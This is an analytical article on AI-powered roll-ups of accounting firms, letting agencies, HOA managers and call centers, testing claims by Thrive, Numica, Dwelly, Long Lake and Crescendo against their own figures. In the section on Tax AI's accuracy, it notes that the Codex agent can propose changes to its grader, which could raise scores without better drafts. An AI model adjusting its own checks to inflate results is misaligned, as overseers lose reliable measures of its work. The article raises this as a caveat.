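These were successful sales, so the failures are missing, and a search fund usually grows one company instead of combining dozens. Still, an AI roll-up is meant to grow and widen its margin at the same time, which most of these owners did not manage.

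The Institute for Private Capital's *Independent Sponsors* (2026), a study from the University of North Carolina, looked at investors who raise money for one purchase at a time. Multiples rose by an average of 3.5 while these investors owned a company, which would take the imaginary firm from 6 to 9.5. The study attributes the increase to the investors' work in building the companies. Some of it probably did come from that work, since a larger and better-run company is worth a higher multiple. But multiples also rise when buyers have more money to spend, and we can't tell from an average how much of the increase came from each.

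QuantFi gives supporters of AI roll-ups another reason to expect re-rating, arguing that buyers will value a service business differently once its margin and recurring revenue resemble a software company's. Higher margins raise a firm's value even without re-rating. At eight times profit, a firm with $10 million in revenue is worth $6.4 million if its margin is 8%, and $20 million if its margin is 25%. Re-rating would add to that increase by raising the multiple, but buyers may decide that the firm is still an accounting practice rather than something like a software company.

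In *AI-powered Roll-ups*, Patwa advises founders to look for trades where they can buy firms at two to five times EBITDA, which leaves room for the multiple to rise. In December 2025, Patwa praised the model for avoiding "an overreliance on financial engineering", but the more of the return that comes from buying firms at three times EBITDA and selling them at eight, the more the model relies on financial engineering. Patwa later launched Tenet, a firm that invests in new AI roll-ups, and a month after that surveyed more than 100 investors for the *AI Roll-up Investor Sentiment Report* of March 2026.

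Firms at such prices may be scarce. Tower Research's *The AI Services Opportunity Starts at Zero* argues that private equity funds have already assessed most service businesses and know roughly what they are worth. The investment firm behind the essay backs service companies built from scratch, so it has an interest in the argument, but the arithmetic supports it. If rival bidders pushed the price of the imaginary firm from 6 to 7.8 times EBITDA, the buyer would pay $15.6 million, and the seller would collect the whole value of the AI savings before the buyer installed any software. Bhargava says General Catalyst's companies already pay extra for firms whose leaders want the technology.

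Re-rating turns into cash most directly when the owner sells. An owner like Thrive, which says it wants to keep its firms permanently, can instead raise money by selling new shares at the higher price, or pay for the next firm partly in shares.

### Using the cash to buy more firms

*So You Want to Do an AI-Enabled PE Roll-Up?* (Park and Shih, 2025) describes buyers spending the extra cash from AI on more companies. Bhargava calls a company that keeps reinvesting in this way a "compounder". His models are Constellation Software and the industrial groups Danaher and TransDigm, which have for many years used the cash from one acquisition to pay for the next.

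Compounding is slow at first. A firm bought at six times EBITDA takes six years to earn back its purchase price, and longer after taxes and equipment replacement. With the AI savings, the imaginary firm needs about four and a half years before those costs. Ten such firms would together earn $26 million a year, enough to buy about two more annually before tax. A young roll-up can't wait that long, so it raises money from investors or borrows.

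The buyer can also ask sellers to take part of the price in shares. QuantFi reports that General Catalyst's companies typically pay 60 to 70% in cash, with founders keeping about 30% as equity. If sellers take 30% of a $12 million price in shares, the buyer needs $8.4 million in cash. Bhargava described sellers who accept because they think their shares could be worth ten times as much later. The buyer keeps more cash for the next purchase but gives up part of the gain.

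Borrowing increases the buyer's percentage gain or loss. Suppose the buyer of the $12 million firm borrows half the price. If the firm's value rises to $15.6 million, the buyer's $6 million becomes $9.6 million after repaying the loan, a gain of 60% before interest. If the price cut reduces the firm's value to $9.6 million, the buyer's $6 million falls to $3.6 million, a loss of 40%. Bhargava says General Catalyst's companies generally use no debt in their early purchases, which also means they don't have to cut jobs to pay interest.

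### What General Catalyst is aiming for

In its August 2025 essay, General Catalyst set out both its 30 to 40% margin target and a goal of doubling profit margins. Doubling gets a firm to that range only if it starts at 15 to 20%. A typical service firm, at 5 to 10%, would reach 10 to 20%. Accounts of the target often treat the two goals as the same, so readers need the starting figure to judge a report that a roll-up has doubled its margins.

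The essay gives no overall figure for how much work AI would automate, and other accounts differ. Bhargava told The Cognitive Revolution that AI could do 30 to 70% of the tasks in the ten trades his team chose. Loizos gives 30 to 50%, and up to 70% in call centers. Sourcery's *Inside General Catalyst’s $1.5B AI Roll-Up Engine* also gives 30 to 50%, but of repetitive tasks, which are only part of the work. The clearest figure comes from Bhargava's team, which chooses only trades where AI could automate at least 30% of working hours.

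That minimum is twice the 15% in the worked example. If the imaginary firm saved 30% of all its labor and its software bill doubled, EBITDA would be $3.2 million, and its 32% margin would fall within General Catalyst's range. The firm that started with a 10% margin would reach only 22%. To reach 30%, it would need to automate about half its labor, as Bhargava's estimate assumes.

The claim that each employee will handle two or three times as many clients depends on large time savings. Serving twice as many clients means saving half the hours on each job, and serving three times as many means saving two-thirds. Saving 30% lets the same people do about 1.4 times as much work. QuantFi suggests that automating 40% of the labor would let each person handle two to three times more work, but the result would be closer to 1.7 times as much.

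Asked how much labor AI saves for each dollar spent on it, Bhargava said his team doesn't focus on savings. Ideally, the team wants a firm to double its revenue within three years while its costs rise by 20%. The imaginary firm would then have revenue of $20 million, costs of $9.6 million and a margin of 52%. At a multiple of six, it would be worth over $62 million, five times its purchase price, even without a re-rating.

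Bhargava called doubling revenue in three years a broad target. It takes growth of about 26% a year, well above the 10 to 20% in General Catalyst's essay from the same month. Nearly all of the gain would come from new clients paying current prices.

Mayfield, another venture firm, uses different measures. Its managing director, Navin Chaddha, told TechCrunch's Loizos that a service company whose AI does 80% of the work could have a blended gross margin of 60 to 70% and keep 20 to 30% of revenue as net income. Gross margin subtracts only the direct cost of serving clients, not expenses such as management, sales and rent. It is usually much higher than an EBITDA margin, so Mayfield's 60 to 70% is not necessarily more ambitious than General Catalyst's 30 to 40%.

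## How is an accounting firm's work rebuilt?

The time saving of about 30% that Thrive Holdings reports is for one task, preparing income tax returns. Thrive's accounting company, Current, tried software called Tax AI on 7,000 returns during the 2026 filing season. Engineers from Thrive and OpenAI built it with Current's accountants over about six months. *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* (Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. All four authors work for Thrive or OpenAI, so their account is detailed but not neutral.

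OpenAI (2025) wanted to start with accounting and IT services because much of the work is repetitive and follows rules. Current's accountants pointed the engineers to tax preparation. The accountants prepare tens of thousands of returns each season from millions of documents. Data entry alone can take eight hours for a fairly complex return.

Numica, a much smaller buyer, tries to automate more of the firm at once. It moves nearly all of a practice's daily work onto its own software, including bookkeeping, billing and email sorting.

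### From client files to a draft return

A client might earn a salary, have some savings and rent out two houses. The client sends the accountant a W-2, the form an employer uses to report wages, and a 1099, which a bank uses to report interest. The records for the houses are messier and consist of a spreadsheet of repairs, several emails and a handwritten note of when tenants moved in and out. Without Tax AI, the accountant opens each file, finds the numbers and types them into the firm's tax software, often with last year's return at hand.

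With Tax AI, the accountant uploads the files and any notes about the client. The software separates files that contain several documents and labels each document by type. It then extracts the values the return needs and attaches a citation to each one. If the draft shows $1,840 for repairs, the accountant can go straight to the source to check it.

Next, Tax AI maps each value to a field in the tax software. The $1,840 has to go under repairs for the right house. The accountant then opens the filled-in draft, corrects it and approves the filing.

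The pilot covered Form 1040, the US return for individuals, and Form 1041, the return for estates and trusts. At first Tax AI processed simple documents such as W-2s and 1099s. Later in the season it also processed harder ones, including K-1s, which report a person's share of a partnership's or trust's income. Harder documents take longer to enter by hand, so each addition saved more time per return than the last.

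### How corrections improve the software

Early in the pilot, accountants corrected the drafts, but the software didn't record enough about why. A changed number might mean that Tax AI had misread a document, or had read it correctly but put the number in the wrong field, so an engineer had to ask. The developers changed the software to record what Tax AI proposed, what the accountant changed and what went into the filed return.

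Srinivasan and colleagues use rental property to show what happens to these records. US landlords report rental income on a form called Schedule E, where they also enter "fair rental days", the number of days they rented out the property at a fair price. The number matters because a landlord who also stays in the property can usually deduct only part of its costs.

Suppose Tax AI leaves a field blank and the accountant enters 210. The system compares the draft with the filed return, field by field, and records both values along with whether the difference seems worth fixing. Many differences aren't errors. The accountant may prefer to present something another way, or the tax software may have carried over a value from last year's return.

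One blank field may be an accident, so the system groups similar differences from many returns. If accountants keep filling in the rental days, Tax AI probably has a recurring problem. The groups might also show that it mishandles "other expenses" or confuses two properties whose records arrived together. Once people have reviewed a pattern, it becomes an eval, a test set with known right answers. For rental days, the eval consists of clients' rental records and the number of days Tax AI should have found in them.

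Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then looks for the cause. It can read but not change the original documents, the draft and the filed return, and it works on a separate copy of the code. Tax AI may have no place to store the number of rental days, may be looking in the wrong document, or may find the number but fail to pass it to the tax software. Codex writes a fix and runs the eval again. It also runs a broader set of tests, because a change that finds more rental days could cause new errors elsewhere, such as in rental expenses. If the fix passes, Codex submits it to the engineers, who decide whether to use it.

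OpenAI calls Tax AI "self-improving", which is true only in a limited sense. The fixes in the example change the code around the AI model, and people still correct the returns, review the patterns and approve the new code. Codex does much of the investigation and programming between those steps, which saves time because engineers can otherwise spend weeks tracing such errors.

The work on rental properties took about six weeks and a lot of engineers' time. By the end, Tax AI had reached 90% precision and 90% recall, meaning that 90% of the values it entered were right and that it correctly entered 90% of the values it should have. If the rental records called for 100 values, it would typically enter 100 and get ten wrong, which the accountant would still have to find and correct. The team reused much of this work for Schedule C, which covers income from a person's own business, and Schedule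 A, which covers deductions such as mortgage interest and gifts to charity.

Srinivasan and colleagues say the engineers have access to accountants and their data because Thrive owns the firms. A software vendor would need each customer's permission to compare its drafts with the filed returns.

### Which cases go back to people

An accountant reviews every draft before filing. Tax AI is meant to fill in only the values it can place with confidence, so the accountant also fills in any it leaves out.

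Some corrections also reflect tax judgment, and the engineers don't try to turn those into coding tasks. A landlord who replaces half a roof may have made a repair, which is deductible at once, or an improvement, which the landlord has to deduct over many years. Two good accountants could disagree, but an eval needs a single right answer. When the evidence is unclear or a task doesn't seem safe to automate, the case goes to the team that develops Tax AI, and Codex doesn't attempt a fix.

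The loop depends on accountants noticing mistakes. If a reviewer approves a wrong number, that number goes into the filed return, and the comparison counts Tax AI as correct. Reviewers may also become less careful as the drafts improve, because they find fewer errors. A firm could check for missed errors by having a second accountant prepare some of the same returns without seeing the draft.

### What the pilot found

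Current reported that participating firms saved an average of 31% of their preparation time. Srinivasan and colleagues put the saving at about a third and add that throughput, the number of returns the same staff can prepare in the same time, rose by about 50%.

The time saved and the extra returns prepared are the same gain measured in two ways, so an investor who counted both would count the same hours twice. If a return used to take three hours and now takes two, the accountant saves a third of the time and can prepare three returns instead of two in six hours, which is 50% more. With Current's more exact figure of 31% for the time saved, the increase would be about 45%.

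The pilot was also small compared with the company. If an average return took ten hours to prepare, saving 31% of the time on 7,000 returns would free about 21,700 hours, roughly what 11 full-time employees work in a year. Current has over 2,000 employees, so the pilot would have freed about half a percent of their time. Current says it is helping its other firms adopt the software, and the saving could become much larger if they use it for most of their returns.

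Outsiders also can't easily tell how much of the saving came from the software. As The Next Web noted, Thrive published no baseline, so they don't know how long the returns took before the software or how the firms measured their hours. The firms that joined the pilot may also have been the ones most eager to use AI. One of the first was Larson Gross, in Bellingham, Washington, whose managing partner praised the project in Current's announcement.

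Current also offers its firms "global delivery", which in accounting usually means staff in other countries. Preferred CFO's *Powered by Current* lists greater capacity at busy times and AI that processes documents among the benefits of belonging to the group. If a firm began using more outside staff in the same season as Tax AI, its own accountants would have spent fewer hours on each return even if the software saved no time.

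Firms can buy similar software without selling themselves. Thomson Reuters (2026), which sells an AI product called CoCounsel to accounting firms, reports that users save an average of 32% of their time per task. This isn't a close comparison, because the figure comes from the seller and the tasks include tax research as well as preparation. But Thomson Reuters also sells Ready to Review, which gathers a client's information and drafts a Form 1040 much as Tax AI does. A partner at CLH, an early adopter, said it saves about an hour on each simple return. If products like these work as well as Tax AI, a firm doesn't need Thrive as an owner to save the time. Thrive would then have to gain by improving its software faster than the sellers do, or by making better use of the saved hours.

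### What "up to 97% accuracy" can mean

Srinivasan and colleagues say that Tax AI drafts returns with "up to 97% accuracy". This is a maximum, which might come from the best week of the season or the easiest kind of return, and the typical result could be much lower. Current's announcement six days later gave the figure as "up to 98 percent". In August, The Next Web listed 98% among Thrive's results without the "up to", which makes it sound like an average.

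The 97% figure probably refers to fields, in which case a return with 200 fields would have six that were wrong or missing. Fixing them may take a few minutes if the accountant knows where they are, but otherwise a reviewer has to check all 200 fields. Some errors, such as a misspelled street name, may do no harm, but an extra zero in a client's income could lead to a large tax bill.

Srinivasan and colleagues give a more useful measure, the share of returns in which Tax AI got at least 75% of the fields right. That share rose from a quarter when the pilot began to 86% six weeks later. The shares with at least 90% of fields right, and with every field right, grew even faster, though Srinivasan and colleagues don't say what those shares were at the start.

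Even when 86% of returns reached the 75% level, about one in seven had more than a quarter of its fields wrong or missing. The average at that point could not have been 97%. It would have been at most 96.5%, even if every return above the 75% level had been perfect and the rest had fallen just short of it. The real average was almost certainly lower, though it may have risen later in the season.

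The improvement is still large, and it came while Tax AI was moving on to harder returns. Some of it probably came from covering more kinds of documents, which is a real gain because the accountant has less to type. Software that can't yet handle a K-1, for example, leaves all the related fields for the accountant. The test may also have changed. Codex can propose changes to the grader, the code that decides whether an answer is correct, if the grader treats harmless differences as errors. Fixing the grader makes the measure more accurate, but it can also raise the score without improving the drafts.

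The measure also shows only how closely the drafts match what accountants filed, not whether the filed returns were right. To find that out, someone would have to check a sample of the returns against the original documents and the tax rules.

### The accountant who saved 165 hours

One senior accountant at Current spent 180 hours preparing returns last year and 15 this year, according to both companies. The accountant used some of the saved time to call every client and go through their returns with them, and the rest to take on new clients and offer new services.

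That is a saving of 92%, about three times the average of 31%. At the average saving, the same accountant would have needed 124 hours. If ten accountants had each spent the same number of hours before, and one of them saved 92%, the other nine would have saved about 24% on average. At most a third of the group could have saved 92%, and then everyone else would have saved almost nothing.

Neither company explains why this case was so unusual. The accountant may have had many returns that Tax AI handles well, or may have become very good at using it. A colleague may also have taken over some of the preparation. The total doesn't show how quickly the accountant worked, because the number of returns could have changed between the two years. The example is better evidence of what an accountant might do with free time than of how much time the software usually saves.

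### What Numica's software does

Numica buys accounting practices with $700,000 to $5 million in yearly revenue, according to *Numica raises $21M to buy accounting firms from retiring US owners* (Stanciuc, 2026). Practices this small are easier to take over than large firms, and most big buyers ignore them. Their owners often run the office from habit and memory, so the buyer has to replace much more than the data entry.

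Numica's founders had built business software before. Slava Orekoff was a senior vice president at the software company SAP, and Victor Lysenko founded Osome, an accounting startup in Singapore. Their platform, Numica Ledger, is only for practices that Numica owns. The table shows how the work is divided, based on the company's announcement (Numica, 2026) and Orekoff's interview with Gioino.

| Work | What the software does | What people do |
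|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | Imports bank transactions, sorts them into categories and drafts the profit-and-loss statement and balance sheet | Check the results and handle unusual cases |
| Taxes | Prepares federal, state, sales and payroll tax filings | Review every filing, with a CPA signing the final work |
| Client messages | Sorts incoming email, pulls out attached documents and sends them to the right place | Talk to clients and advise them |
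| Running the office | Sends invoices, tracks deadlines and moves each job to its next step | Review the work done for each client |

The accountants also have a new task. Orekoff told Gioino that clients now arrive with advice from ChatGPT on how to structure their taxes, and an accountant has to explain why it doesn't apply to them.

Orekoff also said the software covered about 75% of the practices' workflows in its first year. In May, Numica had said the software "touches over 80%" of operational processes. The two figures may count different things. Numica also grew from over 2,000 clients in May to about 6,000 in November, and some of the practices it added may not have finished moving to the new system.

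Neither figure means that AI does three-quarters of the work. A workflow counts as covered even if an accountant then spends an hour checking the result. If the software covered 75% of working hours and saved a third of that time, it would save 25% of all hours. Preparing a payroll filing and advising a family on the sale of its restaurant might also each count as one workflow, though the second takes far longer.

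### Numica's margins

When Numica bought its first practice, in New York, the practice's profit margin was 37%. Two months later it was 52%, according to company figures that Gioino reported, and Numica expects it to reach 70% eventually. Before the software was introduced, the margin was already near the top of the 30 to 40% range that General Catalyst hopes its companies will reach with AI.

A small practice can show a high margin because the owner often takes most of their pay as profit rather than salary, which leaves much of the cost of their work out of the firm's expenses. A buyer has to pay someone to do that work after the owner leaves. Numica doesn't say how it treated the owner's pay in either figure, so the two may not be comparable with the margins of larger firms.

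The change is also surprisingly large. Suppose the practice had $1 million in yearly revenue. At a 37% margin, its costs were $630,000. To reach 52% on the same revenue, it would have had to cut them by 24%, to $480,000. At 70%, they would be only $300,000, less than half of what they were when Numica bought the practice.

AI may have produced some of the 24% cut, but two months is very little time to retrain staff and change how they work. The practice may also have cut office costs, as any roll-up would try to do, raised its prices, or lost an employee. An accounting practice earns much more in some months than in others, so a margin measured over a short period could rise simply because tax season had begun. If Numica pays its engineers and managers centrally, their cost may not appear in the practice's accounts.

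The margin figures cover only the first of Numica's seven practices. Full-year results for all seven, including a share of the central costs, would be much better evidence.

Orekoff (2026) suggests good tests for claims like these in *Financial Engineer or Operator?*, an article for accountants who are thinking of selling. He advises them to ask how much time the buyer's AI has saved on tasks such as reconciliation, and whether there are fewer errors to fix. He also suggests asking how many clients each accountant serves now, how many the buyer expects them to serve later, and whether the firm could buy the same tools itself. Numica's figures for workflows and margin don't answer these questions. Thrive's pilot answers the question about time, though only for tax preparation, and partly answers the one about errors.

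### Bookkeeping

Thrive and OpenAI are now using the design of Tax AI to build software for bookkeeping and audit. Current wants to offer clients tax, audit and accounting services together.

Bookkeeping should suit the improvement loop well. Most clients file one tax return a year, but a bookkeeper closes the accounts every month, so the software can get corrections 12 times as often. The books can also be checked against bank records. If the books show $40,000 in an account and the bank shows $38,000, someone knows to look for the cause of the $2,000 difference.

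Bank records can't show whether a payment is in the right category, though. Numica says its software categorizes transactions with more than 90% accuracy. At that rate, a restaurant with 500 transactions a month could still have up to 50 mistakes. If the software records a $9,000 oven as kitchen supplies, the bank balance will still match, but the profit for the month will be too low, and the error may reach the tax return. How long the review takes depends on whether the software can flag the transactions it is likely to have miscategorized.

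Numica's accountants still check their software's output, but some companies go further. In February 2026, the bookkeeping company Pilot announced an "AI Accountant" that it said runs the whole process, from setting up a new client to the monthly close, "with zero human intervention", CPA Practice Advisor reported. The two companies may have different kinds of clients, and Pilot has an obvious reason to make a bold claim. But if Pilot's system works as it says, a small business could get its books done without an accounting practice, and the client relationships Numica paid for would be worth less than it thought.

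Other companies sell AI tools to accounting firms. Basis, founded in 2023, offers agents that prepare financial statements and tax returns and track expenses. Investors valued it at $1.15 billion in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-for-Accounting Startup Basis Hits $1.15 Billion Valuation* (2026). An independent practice can therefore buy tools for many of the tasks that Numica automates, but it has to install them and change its routines on its own.

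### Audit

In an audit, an accountant examines a company's records and gives an opinion on whether its financial statements are fair. Much of the work is comparing documents. For example, to test whether sales are real, an auditor might pick 60 from the books, look for the matching invoices and payments, then write down what each one showed.

Software companies have started with these tasks. Thomson Reuters (2025) introduced a tool that helps auditors match evidence and document their work. Wolters Kluwer (2026) offers AI workflows that use a firm's audit methods and documents to help auditors analyze information, under human oversight. Both companies are describing their own products, and neither gives figures for the time saved in an audit.

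Thrive may find it harder to build an improvement loop for audits than for tax returns. A filed return contains hundreds of specific values that the accountant has approved, and the system can compare each one with the draft. Some audit tasks, such as matching an invoice to a payment, also have clear answers, so the software could learn from corrections to them. But the auditor's main conclusion is a judgment about the financial statements as a whole. If an audit misses a fraud, it may take years for anyone to discover it.

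## How is the work of rental agencies and property managers rebuilt?

Software can take over only part of a rental agency's work, because the agency also has to show homes, get boilers fixed and settle arguments over deposits. Dwelly, a London company founded in 2024, has published more figures than most on how large that part is. It buys British letting agencies, which find tenants for landlords and often manage the homes afterward. By November 2026 it ran 20 agencies with more than 17,000 homes, according to *‘Autonomy is earned’* (Constantin, 2026), an article based on an interview with co-founder Dan Lifshits.

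### The steps of letting a home

Most agency staff work at desks. Lifshits estimates that in a typical branch of 10 to 15 people, only one is usually out showing homes or doing other physical work (Kahn, 2026, *A startup buying up U.K. real estate brokers and streamlining their processes*). The rest handle emails, phone calls and scheduling.

The table covers the stages of a rental, from the listing to the end of the tenancy. It includes what Dwelly and its investors say Dwelly's software does, as well as tools that other companies sell to agencies.

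| Step | What AI can do | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Listing | Answer enquiries by phone, email and text | Inspect the home and agree the rent with the landlord |
| Viewings | Schedule visits and coordinate open houses | Unlock the door and show people around |
| Tenant screening | Check applicants' backgrounds and manage their offers | Choose between close applicants, for lawful reasons |
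| Contract | Request the holding deposit and process compliance documents | Judge unusual terms and answer for legal mistakes |
| Rent collection | Track payments and send reminders | Decide between a payment plan and legal action |
| Repairs | Sort requests by urgency and chase contractors | Fix the fault, and decide who pays if that is unclear |
| Disputes | Gather the messages and dates | Inspect the damage, hear both sides and negotiate |

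When several people apply for a flat, Dwelly's software decides when it has good enough applications to forward to the landlord, interprets the landlord's answer and tells every applicant the outcome. It then requests a holding deposit from the chosen applicant to reserve the home, and sends a reminder if no money arrives within 12 hours. Under an earlier fixed rule, Dwelly moved on to someone else after 48 hours. The AI now assesses whether the applicant still wants the flat, since they may only be traveling, and a member of staff has to confirm before it drops anyone.

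Lifshits said the AI runs this workflow from end to end. But he also said staff still choose which applications go to the landlord about 80% of the time, so most lettings probably involve a person at this stage.

Agencies have good reason to be slow to let software select tenants. A tax firm can check its software by comparing each draft with the return the accountant filed. A rental agency learns whether the tenant it chose pays the rent, but never whether the people it turned down would have paid. If the software wrongly rejects self-employed applicants, for example, the agency's later records won't reveal the mistake.

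Software can help property managers coordinate repairs. When a tenant reports that the heating has failed, a chatbot can take the details at any hour and pass the job on. If an agent then phones a contractor, the AI can take notes, record the deadline and send follow-up messages, Dwelly's head of acquisitions said in The Intermediary's *The Interview… Sam Humphreys, head of M&A at Dwelly* (2026). A repair that takes weeks may need only an hour of a plumber's time. Software can shorten the wait if the cause is an unread email or a forgotten quote, but not if the plumber is waiting for a part.

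### What "55% of steps" means

Dwelly says, based on a September estimate, that its AI completes about 55% of the steps in a letting without a person. Before it began introducing its new AI agents in April, every step needed a person, and each letting took at least 28 "manual touches" between agreeing a price with the landlord and the tenant moving in. Staff now see about 25 items per letting and can approve nearly half with one click. About 13 still need real work, and Dwelly wants to reduce that to five.

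Staff now have to look at a letting 25 times instead of 28, a fall of only about 11%. The number of times they have to do more than give a one-click approval has fallen by 54%. That is close to the 55% of steps said to involve no human, so Dwelly may be counting one-click approvals among those steps. The figures could also be consistent if a letting has about 56 steps, of which the AI finishes 31 alone and sends 25 to staff.

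Neither figure measures time. Suppose the 15 touches that no longer need real work took three minutes each, and the 13 that remain take 20 minutes each. Staff would then have spent 305 minutes on a letting before and at least 260 now, a saving of at most 15%. The real saving could be much larger, but measuring it would require a record of staff hours.

### How Dwelly grew

Dwelly's founders considered selling software to agencies but decided against it. Chief executive Ilia Drozdov told Kahn that a software company gets the equivalent of 1.5 to 2% of an agency's profit-and-loss account, while an owner gets all of it. Landlords are also hard to win one at a time, because a typical British tenancy lasts about three years and a landlord has little reason to look for a new agent while the home is occupied. Lifshits called the roll-up a way of "tactically buying a customer base".

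The UK has many rental agencies to buy. By Dwelly's count, about 20,000 firms manage 5.5 million rental homes there, and the largest 100 have less than 30% of the market. BusinessCloud reported that Dwelly's purchases included Lime Property, with about 1,000 homes, and Move Property, with about 1,100 across three branches. Dwelly's founders said it had bought 10 agencies by February 2026, and Pulse 2.0's *Dwelly Announces $170 Million Series B To Scale AI-Native Residential Lettings Platform* put the total at 16 by July.

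In February, Drozdov aimed for Dwelly to manage 50,000 homes by the end of the year, but in late November it managed about a third of that.

The company raised $93 million in February and $170 million in July. Almost half of the $263 million total is debt from the lender Trinity Capital. Bhargava said General Catalyst's companies generally don't borrow for their early purchases, but Dwelly, which General Catalyst backs, had arranged a £37 million loan facility by the time it owned ten agencies. The announcements don't show how much Dwelly has drawn.

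In August 2025, when Dwelly had six agencies, its investor General Catalyst reported that EBITDA margins had doubled at the agencies where Dwelly's technology was fully in place. General Catalyst did not say how many agencies that was or what their margins had been before.

Other agencies can get similar tools for less. *Property software firm adds AI tools for admin tasks* (Loc, 2026) describes new features from the software company Veco for compliance documents, supplier invoices and repair reports. The Property Franchise Group already uses an AI system called Enteka to answer enquiries in more than 210 offices. *Property Franchise Group invests £900,000 in AI platform* (Loc, 2026) reports that the group bought a quarter of Enteka for that sum. Dwelly's software does more than answer enquiries, but competitors can automate that part for less than $263 million.

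### Can one manager look after 300 homes?

Dwelly's best-known claim is that each of its property managers handles more than 300 homes, compared with about 100 for a traditional manager. At those rates, 1,000 homes would need three or four managers instead of about ten.

Dwelly's total staff in February was much larger than that ratio suggests. It had close to 300 employees for just over 10,000 homes, or about 30 per 1,000. Excluding the roughly 40 engineers, analysts and product staff at headquarters, it had about 26 per 1,000. If each manager had handled 300 homes, 33 managers could have covered them all, and about eight in nine employees would have been doing other work.

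Drozdov also expected the company to have more than 1,500 employees when it reached 50,000 homes, which is again about 30 per 1,000. That ratio seems high for a company that expects AI to triple what its managers can do, but many of those employees would have come with agencies that Dwelly had only just bought, before its software could save them much time. The February headcount also predates the new AI agents and Dwelly's July announcement of the 300-home figure. A current headcount would be a much better test of whether Dwelly needs fewer people per home.

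Central teams could explain part of the gap. If a branch manager used to answer repair calls and chase late rent, and a central office now does both, the manager can take on more homes without AI. The company saves money only if the central office needs fewer people than the branches did. Dwelly may also have changed who counts as a manager, for example by leaving out employees who only find tenants or supervise the AI. Some homes also take much less work because the agency finds the tenant but the landlord arranges repairs.

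The starting figure is uncertain too. PYMNTS treated 100 homes per manager as Dwelly's own figure from before AI was introduced. But The Next Web's *Dwelly raises $170M to turn UK lettings agencies into software* compared the 300 with what a traditional manager might handle, and warned that no independent auditor had checked Dwelly's figures. If managers at the agencies Dwelly bought already handled 150 homes each, the number has doubled rather than tripled.

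If an agency really could manage 1,000 homes with seven fewer managers, it would save about £300,000 a year, or 15% of revenue. This estimate uses Dwelly's figures for rent and commissions, which suggest that 1,000 homes bring in about £2 million a year in fees. In PYMNTS's *UK PropTech Startup Dwelly Adds 1,000 Properties With Lime Property Acquisition*, Lifshits put staff costs in the trade at over 65% of revenue. Staff would therefore cost about £1.3 million, or about £43,000 for each of 30 employees. If the agency had to add three people to a central team, the saving would fall to about 9% of revenue.

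### Long Lake and homeowner associations

Long Lake, which bought Amex GBT, started with the management of homeowners' associations, or HOAs. Owners in many American housing developments belong to an HOA, which collects fees, looks after shared property and enforces rules on things like fences and parking. An elected board of residents usually runs the association and often hires a management company for the daily work. FFL Partners, an investment firm that has backed a company in this trade, counts about 9,500 HOA management companies and more than 370,000 associations in the US.

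Long Lake's AI answers residents' questions and drafts papers for board meetings, according to QuantFi. Action Property Management, a separate management company, says in its *2026 Trends in Technology and AI for HOAs* that its AI reads each association's governing documents and prepares answers to common questions about rules and responsibilities. A chatbot uses these answers to reply to residents, employees use them on the phone, and new managers read them to learn about an association they are taking over.

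AI can tell a resident at midnight how high a fence may be, but the board still has to decide whether to allow a higher one because a neighbor has a large dog. Board papers carry more risk than routine replies, because the volunteers on the board may vote on a budget or a roofing contract after reading little else. So a manager has to check the AI's draft against the association's accounts and the contractors' bids.

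General Catalyst reported that AI had made Long Lake's HOA staff 25 to 30% more productive. In May 2026, Long Lake's chief executive, Alexander Taubman, put the extra capacity across its businesses at 30 to 40%, according to a summary of No Priors' podcast episode *Amex Global Business Travel* (2026). Dwelly claims the equivalent of a 200% gain. General Catalyst backs both companies. HOA managers and rental agents do different jobs, but both spend much of their time on messages, contractors and paperwork. The gap between the companies' figures is therefore another reason to suspect that software alone doesn't explain Dwelly's.

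Taubman says Long Lake uses the freed time to serve more customers rather than to cut jobs. According to the trade publication Business Travel News Europe, he said growth at its HOA companies had risen from 0–5% a year to more than 20%. Elad Gil, who hosted the interview, is an investor in Long Lake, so it was not a strong test of the claim. At 20% growth a year, staff who can handle 30% more work will be fully busy again in less than 18 months. After that, Long Lake has to improve the software further or hire.

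The number of HOA firms it has bought is less clear. General Catalyst counted 18 acquisitions by August 2025, and Amex GBT was the 31st, but both totals include firms in other trades, such as architecture services and specialty tax.

QuantFi also reports that Long Lake reached $100 million in EBITDA in under two years, after raising $670 million. The EBITDA figure appears to cover the whole company, and outsiders can't readily check it because Long Lake is private. Even if the figure is right, it is weak evidence of what AI contributed, because at six times EBITDA, $670 million would buy firms that already earned about $112 million a year.

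### What happens to service after the purchase?

Dwelly says its AI speeds up repairs, but its figures vary. In Property118's *What does AI really mean for the letting industry?*, its head of acquisitions put the reduction in repair time at about a third. The company's opinion piece in The Negotiator, *Concerns about AI and the property industry are misplaced*, put it at 40%. Kahn reported a 60% fall, from about 50 days to 20, but the 50 days is an industry average, not the time Dwelly's own agencies took before it bought them. The software may have improved between these statements, or they may measure different things.

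Accounts of how long Dwelly takes to find a tenant differ even more. The opinion piece says it can do so in one or two days, which may be the best case, while Drozdov told Kahn that it takes just under two weeks, compared with an industry standard of about three.

These figures all come from Dwelly, not from tenants or landlords. In Property Industry Eye's *Fast growing agency completes fourth acquisition of the year*, one former agency owner praised Dwelly's respect for local knowledge and predicted that landlords would benefit, but that owner had just sold to Dwelly.

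Client numbers don't measure residents' experience either, because residents often don't choose the company that serves them. A landlord picks the letting agent, so a tenant whose calls go unanswered can't switch agents without moving out. An unhappy homeowner has to persuade the board to replace the management company. Dwelly could keep every landlord, and Long Lake could grow by 20% a year, even if residents' experience got worse.

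Repair records would be more useful if they also counted how often tenants report the same fault again, because an agency can cut its average repair time by closing jobs before the fault is fixed.

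## How is the work of call centers and IT help desks rebuilt?

Call centers and IT help desks suit AI because they answer many similar requests and keep a record of each one. But they can close a request without solving the problem.

General Catalyst started Crescendo, the customer service company in PYMNTS's August report. Crescendo owns an outsourcer, a firm that answers calls, chats and emails for other companies. In IT support, General Catalyst backs Titan, and Thrive Holdings has Shield Technology Partners. Titan and Shield buy managed service providers, which run other companies' computers and IT help desks for a recurring fee.

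### One request, from complaint to refund

A customer whose new boots leak might ask for a refund through the chat window on the shop's website. The AI works out what the customer wants, then looks up the order and the shop's return policy. If the customer bought the boots within the last 30 days, the AI can approve the refund, send a return label and say when the money should arrive.

Crescendo's software follows similar steps and hands the request to a person when its confidence falls below a preset threshold, according to Sacra's company profile *Crescendo*. Crescendo also has rules for what the AI may do alone and what needs human approval. For example, a shop might let the AI refund $80 but require a person to approve an $800 refund, however confident the AI is.

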